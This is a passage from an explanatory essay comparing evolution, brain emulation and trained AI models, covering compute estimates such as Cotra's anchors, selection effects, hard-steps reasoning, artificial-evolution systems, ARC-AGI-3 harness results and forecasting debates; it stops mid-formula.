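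Baum argues that children inherit most of what they need to learn language, so learning a word means labeling a concept the brain is already prepared for. He cites children who turned their parents' pidgin, a simplified mixture of languages, into a full language, which groups of adults don't do. Language models start with random weights and still learn grammar, so a machine can learn language without this inheritance. But Cotra estimates that GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, so inborn preparation may still explain why children need so much less.

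The two views are compatible if evolution refined the learning rule itself. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) explores this by evolving a small set of rules for how connections change with experience, instead of storing the connections. Place cells suggest that real brains similarly combine inherited structure with learning.

The balance between innate and learned behaviour also varies between species. Most insect behaviour is innate, while humans spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. If someone could run a fly's genome on a computer, they would get most of what a fly can do, but a human genome would give them only a newborn, which would still have much to learn.

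## Repeating evolution on a computer

A genome holds the results of evolution's search, but nobody knows how to run a genome on a computer. Programmers could try to repeat the search instead. They would start with simple artificial creatures, keep the ones that performed best, change them at random and continue until something intelligent appeared. Evolution produced intelligence this way, but it took hundreds of millions of years, an enormous number of animals and perhaps a great deal of luck.

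### Three conclusions from one history

People draw three conclusions about AI from evolution's success. The optimistic one is that engineers can design an intelligent machine, because a process with no foresight has already produced intelligent animals. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects proved that heavy objects could fly long before people built aircraft. Chalmers similarly argues that engineers should be much faster than evolution was, because they can plan.

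Advocates of brain emulation conclude that engineers should copy the brain, because it already contains what evolution's search found. Their case doesn't depend on how hard that search was. Moravec's comparison with flight fits their conclusion poorly, though, because successful aeroplanes don't flap their wings as birds do.

A pessimist might conclude that evolution's search was so vast, or so lucky, that engineers who start from nothing will fail. Copying the brain would then be more attractive, because it benefits from evolution's luck without repeating it. But nobody can consistently use evolution to argue both that intelligence is easy to design and that only copying will work.

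In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, he wrote, and an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

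### From evolution to engineering

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the optimistic argument. The "argument from problem difficulty" allows engineers to use any method:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then building a machine as intelligent as a human is not extremely difficult for engineers.
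4. If building one is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably succeed before too long.
5. So engineers will build such a machine before long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the first and fourth premises. "Not hard" in the second premise means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to the human brain, so most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. In the opposite case, which they call Hard Intelligence, only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ develops it.

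The third premise requires separate evidence that engineers are good at this kind of problem, and anyone confident enough about that doesn't need the argument from evolution. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* treats evolution's achievement as an upper limit on how difficult a problem can be. It lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are relatively easy for people and hard for evolution. A counterexample is the living cell, which appeared more than three billion years ago and which nobody has yet built from simple chemicals. The third premise is therefore a plausible guess about intelligence, not a general rule.

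The "argument from evolutionary algorithms" keeps the first two premises but replaces the next two with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of natural selection in a reasonable time. Programmers would use a genetic algorithm, a program that scores a population of candidate designs and breeds the next generation from the best, with random changes. Nobody would have to understand the winning design. Because this version relies on computing power instead of the engineers' cleverness, researchers can estimate how much computing power it would need.

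### Adding up every neuron

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons, because testing an artificial creature would plausibly mean running its brain. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had 10⁵ neurons, roughly as many as a fruit fly, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. This estimate is deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

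To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must run 10⁹ times faster than real time. The cost of each neuron depends on the model. Shulman and Bostrom allow about 1,000 FLOP/s for a very simple one, 100 to 1,000 times less for a model that treats neurons in groups, and up to about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a neuron with many compartments. Using the extremes gives

low: 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1 = 10³⁴ FLOP/s

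high: 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s

Their paper gives the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper figure follows from the inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. It would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps they applied the reduction for grouped neurons twice.

Cotra makes a similar calculation for what she calls the evolution anchor, an estimate of the computation needed for AI based on everything animal nervous systems have computed. She dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. She takes the typical ancestor to be a nematode, a small worm like *C. elegans*. She assumes 10²¹ of these animals were alive at any time and each performed 10⁴ FLOP/s, a little over one operation per second for every synapse.

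10²¹ × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The number 10²⁵ appears in both estimates by coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom use it for a count of neurons, while Cotra uses it for a computing speed. Shulman and Bostrom's final figure is a computing speed, while Cotra's is a total amount of computation. Multiplying their speed by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷, gives a total that can be compared with hers.

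| Estimate | Speed needed to finish in a year | Total operations | Years of hardware progress needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low figure as printed | 10³¹ FLOP/s | 3 × 10³⁸ | 100 |
| Cotra | 3 × 10³³ FLOP/s | 10⁴¹ | 117 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low figure recalculated | 10³⁴ FLOP/s | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 121 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high figure | 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 188 |

The last column starts from the 10¹⁶ FLOP/s of Japan's K computer, which Shulman and Bostrom use for comparison, and uses their assumption that computers become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. They conclude that a century of such progress would not be enough. A century would be just enough under their printed low figure, so the corrected figure fits their conclusion better.

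The corrected low figure is also within a factor of about three of Cotra's, but the agreement is partly luck. Shulman and Bostrom's low figure is based on one operation per second per neuron, while Cotra's figure for worms is based on about 33. She also leaves out insects. If 10¹⁹ insects each had as many synapses as a fruit fly, with the same number of operations per synapse, they would perform more than 50 times as many operations as her worms. Many insects are smaller than fruit flies, but her total could easily be ten times too low.

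An error of that size would be small compared with the gap between either estimate and what existing hardware can do. El Capitan, the supercomputer that could in theory run a simple model of a human brain, can perform about 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. At that speed, 10⁴¹ operations would take nearly two quadrillion years.

### How wasteful was evolution?

A programmer wouldn't have to repeat evolution exactly. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, and intelligence often doesn't help. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, which is a disadvantage for an animal likely to die young. Much of evolution also involved other things, such as immune systems and parasites continually adapting to each other. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal.

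Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid a lot of this waste. They could reward intelligence directly, set a series of gradually harder tests, and intervene when the population gets stuck on a mediocre design. A short test might be enough to judge a creature whose whole life would take a lot of computation to simulate. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, because their size depended on food and space. Natural selection is also a noisy test, whereas engineers could test exactly the behaviour they want.

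Nobody knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Fitting Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations into a year on El Capitan would require saving about 15, so 25 would be more than enough but even 10 would leave the project out of reach. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the savings will be large enough.

Cotra is more hopeful, citing AlphaStar, a program that learned the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Its training took about 10²³ operations, which she estimates is as many as all the animals on Earth performed in a hundredth of a second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. But AlphaStar learned only one game, and its training began with recordings of human players. The comparison is good evidence that engineers can teach a particular skill with far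 less computation than evolution could, but weaker evidence about general intelligence.

Cotra puts only a 10% probability on the evolution anchor being the right guide to how much computation 2020 methods would need to train an AI capable of transforming the economy. She puts 80% on possibilities that require less computation and 10% on even more being needed.

### Simulating the world as well as the brains

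Both estimates leave out the animals' surroundings. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere objects that a program can't calculate what a neuron does without knowing what the animal senses. Even a program that plays Go has to keep track of the board. He estimates that the building game *Minecraft* needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, but a planet with a realistic atmosphere might need more than any existing supercomputer can provide. He doesn't know how detailed a world would have to be for intelligence to evolve in it.

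One reply is that the budget for brains is so large that a detailed world might add little to it. Suppose the programmer spends as much on the surroundings as on the brains, or 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each square metre gets

10²⁵ / (5 × 10¹⁴) = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

A plot ten metres square would get 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, enough to run four copies of *Minecraft*. This would only double the total computation. The programmer could reduce it by simulating a smaller planet or leaving out detail where no animals live.

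The reply is less convincing if every worm needs detailed surroundings. The same budget divided among 10²¹ worms provides only 10⁴ FLOP/s each. If each worm's surroundings needed 10¹¹ FLOP/s, a fifth of what *Minecraft* uses, they would require ten million times as much computation as the brains, and the total would rise to 10⁴⁸ operations.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close imitation of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. Programmers could build a simpler world that rewards abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. Cotra expects a training environment to need much less computing power than the AI being trained in it. Simplifying the environment is reasonable, but it weakens the original argument, which relies on evolution having worked once. Each simplification reduces the computing power needed but also makes the new search less like the one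 that worked.

Cotra also concedes that she may have underestimated how much computation the animals performed. For early creatures with very few neurons, simulating their DNA could take more computation than simulating their neurons.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to build on Sempere's objection but made little progress. They also tried to set an upper limit on the number of operations. Evolution couldn't have used more energy than the Earth received from the Sun, so they converted that energy into operations. This gave a limit of 6 × 10⁴⁰ using the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using that of the whole body. Both are slightly below Cotra's estimate.

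These limits are hard to reproduce. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and Cotra assumes that a brain, which uses about 20 watts, performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Brains running on all that sunlight would perform almost 10⁴⁷ operations in 10¹⁶ seconds, more than a million times the higher of the two limits. The calculation behind the limits may have included only a tiny part of the sunlight, but then the result is not an upper limit of the kind described. It is also a poor guide to simulated worlds, because a computer may need far more energy to simulate a splash of water than the splash contains.

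### Was Earth lucky?

All these figures assume that one run of evolution is enough. If intelligence appears on only one in a million planets with life, a programmer should expect to simulate about a million planets, which raises Cotra's estimate from 10⁴¹ operations to 10⁴⁷. In the Hard Intelligence case, the computation required would be unimaginably large.

Human evolution doesn't show how often intelligence evolves, because every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, even if it almost never evolves. This is an observation selection effect. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. Humans could have evolved in a world without bats or dolphins, so the existence of animals with sonar is some evidence that sonar isn't absurdly hard to evolve.

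Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with an example called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

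Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the observers in a chosen group, known as the reference class. Here that could be everyone in the rooms. Before you see your room number, heads has a probability of ½. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails only 1% are. Seeing your number therefore makes heads much more likely:

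P(heads) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101

The self-indication assumption adds that your own existence is evidence that there are many observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so under this assumption tails is a hundred times as likely before you see your number. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms then raises the odds of heads by a factor of a hundred. The two effects cancel, so the probability of heads is ½.

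The choice of assumption greatly affects what you conclude about how easily intelligence evolves. If you use self-sampling with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, your own existence doesn't help you decide whether such evolution is common or rare, because every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. The self-indication assumption favours the case in which there are more observers like you, so it multiplies the odds of easy evolution over Hard Intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even evidence that multiplied the odds of Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion would hardly change the result.

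That conclusion is suspiciously strong for an argument that uses almost no biology. If you start by giving any chance to the idea that the world contains infinitely many observers like you, the same reasoning makes you certain of it. The self-indication assumption also doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because if intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, few observers would live on a planet where it took 4.5 billion years, or see no sign of aliens. People who accept these consequences can treat the premise that evolution found intelligence easily as well supported. Everyone else needs evidence for it that is unaffected by the selection effect.

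### Octopuses and crows

Animals outside the human line provide some of that evidence. The selection effect guarantees that human ancestors evolved whatever humans needed, but not that other animals evolved the same abilities. Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lineages evolve similar features.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny, worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line split from the human line about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A captive crow named Betty, without being trained to do so, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split off about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to apes in some ways.

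This makes it unlikely that memory, learning and tool use were extremely hard to evolve once animals had nervous systems. But it leaves three ways in which luck could still have been important:

- All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor. If neurons that can form large brains are extraordinarily rare, every clever animal on Earth benefited from the same accident. (Some biologists think comb jellies evolved neurons separately, but they have no brain.)
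- Octopus or crow intelligence may depend on a design that doesn't scale up to human level. A chess program can beat any person at chess, but its methods don't easily extend to other tasks.
- The step from clever animals to humans may have been the lucky one. Nothing else on Earth has taken it, although humans may have prevented that by driving their closest relatives to extinction and occupying the role of main tool-user.

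Some of the remaining possibilities matter more to engineers than others. If the luck was in the chemistry of neurons, someone designing AI may never need to repeat it, and someone copying a brain can take the result from the tissue. If the luck was in the step to human-level thought, a designer would have a more serious problem.

### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence is probably rare. Intelligence took about four billion years to appear on Earth, nearly as long as the Sun will allow life here. Carter saw no reason why evolution should usually take about as long as a star allows. If it were usually much faster, intelligence should have appeared here earlier. He concluded that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve on most planets, and appears only on the few where it happens to evolve in time. Observers will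 always find themselves on one of those few.

The same reasoning limits how many lucky events there could have been. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to a thief who has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. Suppose we hear only about thieves who succeed. A lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will both seem to have taken roughly a quarter of an hour, because any thief who spent longer on them failed. A "hard step" in evolution is a change that would normally take longer than the period in which a planet can support life.

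If life needs n such steps in a fixed order, the chance of completing them by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Let T be the time available. Of the planets that succeed, the share that do so by time t is

(t/T)ⁿ

For the Earth, t is about 4.4 billion years and T about 5.5 billion, so the share is 0.8ⁿ. That is 80% for one hard step, 21% for seven, about 1% for 20, and one in five billion for 100. If intelligence had needed dozens of hard steps, it would very probably have arrived later. Shulman suggests a range of 0 to 7 hard steps.

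The hard steps should also be spread fairly evenly over time. If there were seven and the last occurred when humans evolved, the chance that another occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated is less than 1%. So the changes that turned an ape's brain into a human one probably include at most one hard step.

The model puts an upper limit on the number of hard steps but can't measure their difficulty. A step with odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would leave the same record as one with odds of 1 in 10, since we see only the planets that succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom also describe bad luck that the model can't detect. On most planets, a poor type of nervous system might evolve first and fill every niche that a better one could have used. Those planets would never produce observers, and the planets that did would show no unusual timing.

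Researchers have continued Carter's dispute. In 2021 Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied a statistical model to the dates of major transitions in evolution and concluded that intelligent life is probably very rare. In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Daniel Mills and colleagues questioned whether there were any hard steps. They argue that conditions on the Earth's surface limited the pace of evolution. Complex animals, for example, couldn't evolve until there was enough oxygen. On this view, humans appeared more or less when conditions allowed, and the long delay isn't evidence of luck.

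Mills and colleagues also suggest that a change that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, in lineages that died out without leaving fossils, or that the first success may have prevented later ones. If they are right, intelligence may have evolved more easily than Carter thought, and a programmer could save a lot of time by providing good conditions from the start. But missing fossils are hard to use as evidence for either side, so the dispute remains open.

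### What artificial evolution has achieved

Programmers have been running small versions of evolution for decades. Christoph Adami, a physicist at Michigan State University, told Communications of the ACM that his group evolves artificial genomes that encode brains, puts the brains into virtual creatures and gives them tasks. The resulting control circuits can be very efficient, but they don't follow the rules that human engineers use, and Adami said his group doesn't understand the brains it creates.

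In an earlier experiment, in 2003, Richard Lenski, Adami and two colleagues tested whether evolution needs useful intermediate steps to reach a complex solution. They used Avida, a digital world in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. Programs earned extra time by performing logical operations. When the researchers rewarded simple operations as well as complex ones, 23 of 50 populations evolved the most complex operation. When they rewarded only that one, none of 50 did. This supports the link Shulman and Bostrom draw between easy evolution and a path of small improvements, but it doesn't show whether such a path leads to intelligence.

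Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, told Communications of the ACM that the central question is which ingredients would keep evolution producing new things without end. In 2019 he proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would search simultaneously for a network's architecture, its learning rule, and the environments it trains in. Searching for environments would deal with part of Sempere's problem, because the program would create them itself. That year, Clune and colleagues at Uber also presented POET, which generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains walkers to cross them. A walker that does well on one course can move to another. POET produced walkers that could cross courses too difficult for walkers trained on them from the start.

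Newer systems use a language model to propose the changes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, starts with a program to improve and a test that scores it automatically. The language model reads some of the better versions found so far and suggests edits. The system runs the edited programs, scores them and keeps the promising ones for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dated from 1969. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

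The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Clune and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to a programming assistant that edits its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, including some that perform poorly, because a weak version may lead to a strong one later. Its success rate at fixing a set of software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. The improvement came from better tools and procedures around the language model, which stayed the same.

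These systems do much of what Turing hoped for. The language model can often identify why a program is failing and suggest a sensible repair, which random mutation can't do. But it learned to do this from text and code that people wrote, so its success is better evidence for Turing's idea of an intelligent experimenter than for blind search. AlphaEvolve also needs a fast automatic test for every candidate. Engineers can write one for mathematics or scheduling, but nobody has a comparable test for general intelligence.

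## Trained AI models compared with copied brains

A copied brain would have to compete with trained models such as the language model inside AlphaEvolve. These models can already do far more than any copied brain, though they use much more energy and text than a person does.

### Games without instructions

In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs tests for AI, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

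A language model keeps information from one request to the next only if software feeds it back in, and Astra's score depends heavily on what is fed back. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, returns only the notes the model wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed, and it also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

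| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Memory raised Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. The technology site TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with no extra reasoning than in the standard harness at full effort. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was tested in the standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%.

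People still do better than Astra in the standard harness. But a person remembers earlier turns of a game without writing notes, so the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison. With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describing this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

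People are still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game completed, or $17.78 per solved game. At that rate, the $18,817 spent on Astra's best run would pay people to solve more than 1,000 games, far more than the test contains.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, but nothing copied from a brain has come close to Astra's performance in them. The virtual fly in *Doom* was still dying after thousands of rounds, and four hits in a row at *Pong* was a long rally for DishBrain's neurons.

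### A lifetime of computation

Besides the evolution anchor, Cotra proposed a lifetime anchor, based on the work that one brain does between birth and the age of 32. She assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 32 years is about a billion seconds, so

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives much higher figures in its summary of her report: about 10²⁷ operations for the anchor, and a median of about 10²⁸ after adjustments. The difference is probably an allowance for machines learning less efficiently than brains. Cotra assumed that AI was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander passes on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons would have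 given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, however good AI was at the time.

| | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | 10²³ |
| One brain to the age of 32 | 10²⁴ |
| Training PaLM, a Google model (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Lifetime anchor after Cotra's adjustments | 10²⁸ |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |

In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative reported an estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The estimate is among the largest published for any model, though newer models may have used more. By this estimate, training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as a human brain does by age 32, and evolution took about 200 trillion times as much as the training did.

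The broad abilities of trained AI models are good evidence against the pessimistic view that only a search on evolution's scale can produce such abilities. But the models learned from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced, so this evidence doesn't show that engineers could have produced these abilities without evolution's results.

The figure of 500 lifetimes is also very uncertain, because nobody has measured how many operations a brain performs. Moravec estimated about 10¹³ a second from the workings of the retina, while the spiking network in Sandberg and Bostrom's table needs 10¹⁸ a second. Grok 4's training would equal 50,000 lifetimes by Moravec's estimate and half a lifetime at 10¹⁸ a second. These totals also don't measure ability, since a program can use any amount of computation without learning anything.

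### Energy and data

A brain uses about 20 watts. To estimate the energy used to train Grok 4, we assume that the chips perform 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, including the energy used for cooling. This is roughly right for AI chips of the early 2020s.

brain to age 32: 20 W × 10⁹ s = 2 × 10¹⁰ J, or about 5,600 kWh

training Grok 4: (5 × 10²⁶) / (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁵ J, or about 460 million kWh

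The training run used about 80,000 times as much energy as the brain because it performed 500 times as many operations and used about 170 times as much energy for each one. Feng Guo, whose group built Brainoware, put the gap in energy for equal computing power at a million times or more. Getting that figure with the same chips requires assuming that a brain performs about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

A big advantage of training over education is that a company pays for it only once. Engineers can then run as many copies of the model as they have chips for, while every person has to learn everything from the beginning. With 80,000 copies in use, the training energy per copy would be about the same as one brain's. Each copy also needs energy to run, and a brain uses very little. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of energy per game, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

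Copying a brain onto a computer would not copy its energy efficiency, because the copy would run on the same chips as other software. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated thousands of possible futures for the technology. In most of them, the first human brain emulation needed much more power than a brain, and in some it needed more electricity than the world produced.

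Trained models also need far more text than people do. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, that is about 11 trillion words. Cotra puts normal reading speed at three to four words a second, so reading them all would take about 100,000 years without a break. Someone who took in language at that speed for eight hours a day until the age of 32 would get through about 1.2 billion words, roughly a ten-thousandth of what Llama 3 was trained on.

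Children learn from more than words. If each of the million fibres in one optic nerve carries ten bits a second for 16 hours a day, the nerve carries about 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes over 32 years, more than ten times the size of Llama 3's training text at four bytes a token. But much of this data is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words.

Models also store much less information per token from their training text than from the text they are working on. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the two in his 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights has room for about 0.07 bits per training token, but it holds 320 kilobytes for each token of its current text, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy, an AI researcher who was at OpenAI in its early days, compares the weights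 to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the current text to working memory. This difference may help explain why Astra did so much better when its software preserved more of each game.

In the same interview, Karpathy said one of the main defects of AI agents is that they lack continual learning, so you can't tell them something and expect them to remember it. A full brain emulation would not have this defect, because a brain's synapses change as it works. But hardly any existing emulations include lasting changes in synapses, so nearly all of them share the defect.

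### What replaced evolution's search?

Karpathy argues that animals owe much of their ability to evolution, citing the newborn zebra that runs after its mother within minutes. AI developers don't know how to repeat evolution, so they train a model to imitate text from the internet instead, a stage called pretraining that he describes as "crappy evolution". In an essay that MarketNews reposted, he says that a network with billions of weights needs a rich source of correction to get started. Developers can use trial and error later, once the model has something to build on. He calls the resulting models "ghosts" because they mimic people and have no animal ancestry.

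Karpathy's experience at OpenAI supports his view. He worked there on a program meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The program pressed keys at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of a language model, and Karpathy says these agents are much more competent.

Patel objects that evolution didn't hand down knowledge. Because of the genomic bottleneck, it must have handed down mostly a way of learning. Karpathy replies that pretraining supplies both, since the model absorbs facts and also develops general methods for finding and continuing patterns. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the methods, because he thinks models rely too heavily on what they remember. Astra's results on unfamiliar games support the claim that a trained model has more than stored facts. However,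 AI companies also train their models by trial and error after pretraining, so this ability may not come entirely from text.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask summarises Sutton's argument that babies and animals don't learn by imitation, so models that learn to predict people's words are on the wrong path. Patel describes Sutton's alternative as an AI that would come to understand the world through its senses, as an animal does, without anyone labelling things for it.

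Trask accepts the claim about babies but thinks Sutton overlooks how much computation his approach would need. Discarding everything learned through nature and culture would amount to running evolution again. Karpathy similarly argues that animals don't start from nothing either. The evolution anchor gives some idea of how much computation might be needed, though a good learning algorithm should need much less than random mutation. Sutton's position is strongest for games such as Go, where programs have learned to beat the best players without seeing any human games. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself and always find out who won, but few tasks outside games allow so many attempts with such clear results.

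Karpathy also doubts that people learn to think by reinforcement learning, which he believes they use mainly for physical skills such as throwing. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because assuming that people do learn to think this way helps him predict their behavior. Neither offers an experiment that would settle the question.

Adam Marblestone and Steven Byrnes, who study the brain for lessons about AI, think the important part missing from AI models is the reward system that evolution built. Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that steers the learning. Inherited circuits make sugar pleasant and injury unpleasant, and perhaps make a child care what other people think. AI developers usually give a model a much simpler goal, such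 as predicting the next word or passing a test. The idea is consistent with the small size of the genome, because a set of rewards takes up far less space than a list of synapses, but it is hard to test because nobody has a complete list of the brain's rewards.

A complete copy of a brain would include the inherited circuits, the learning rule and the rewards, so whoever copied it wouldn't need to know which matters most. Existing models leave out much of this. The fruit fly model of Shiu and colleagues, for example, has no learning and no reward signals. If Sutton, Marblestone or Byrnes is right, it lacks what AI developers would most like to copy.

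### Forecasting AI from the brain

In 1988 Moravec predicted that supercomputers would perform 10¹³ operations a second by about 2010. He expected human-level AI at around the same time because he estimated that a human brain performs about that many. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the computers arrived in 2008 but human-level AI did not. He thinks forecasts of this kind can't work.

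Yudkowsky's main reason is that the computing power an AI needs depends on how much its designers know. The requirement falls as they learn more, but nobody can plot how quickly. Knowing how much computing power a brain uses therefore doesn't tell you when computers will have enough for human-level AI. He adds that a brain also runs on 20 watts, yet nobody would expect human-level AI to appear as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks computation looks like a better guide than wattage only because people know less about how brains and machines use it.

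The comparison with watts goes a little too far, because extra computation has improved trained models in a fairly regular way, whereas extra electricity doesn't make a program more capable. A figure from biology can also serve as a rough ceiling, even if it can't give a date. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Moravec falls back on evolution, arguing that engineers with as much computation as blind evolution needed shouldn't find the rest very hard. Yudkowsky replies that supercomputers should then already have matched a spider's agility and eyesight.

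He is confident that engineers could eventually build a mind that uses less computation than a brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps a second, one after another, which lets it do some calculations with much less computation.

Cotra's forecast, now six years old, was for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022), she gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander thinks that a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

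He traces most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She was roughly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, but she assumed that better algorithms would make training only about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Later data put the improvement at three times a year. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7 times a year. She chose a lower rate because she suspected that such a narrow task exaggerated progress.

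Alexander takes the corrected numbers from a 2025 review by John Crox. Counting better algorithms as extra computation, Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, expected the total available for training to grow 3.6 times a year, and it actually grew 10.7 times. Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI as about 12 orders of magnitude. At a constant rate of growth, the time needed to close it is

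years = 12 / log₁₀(growth per year)

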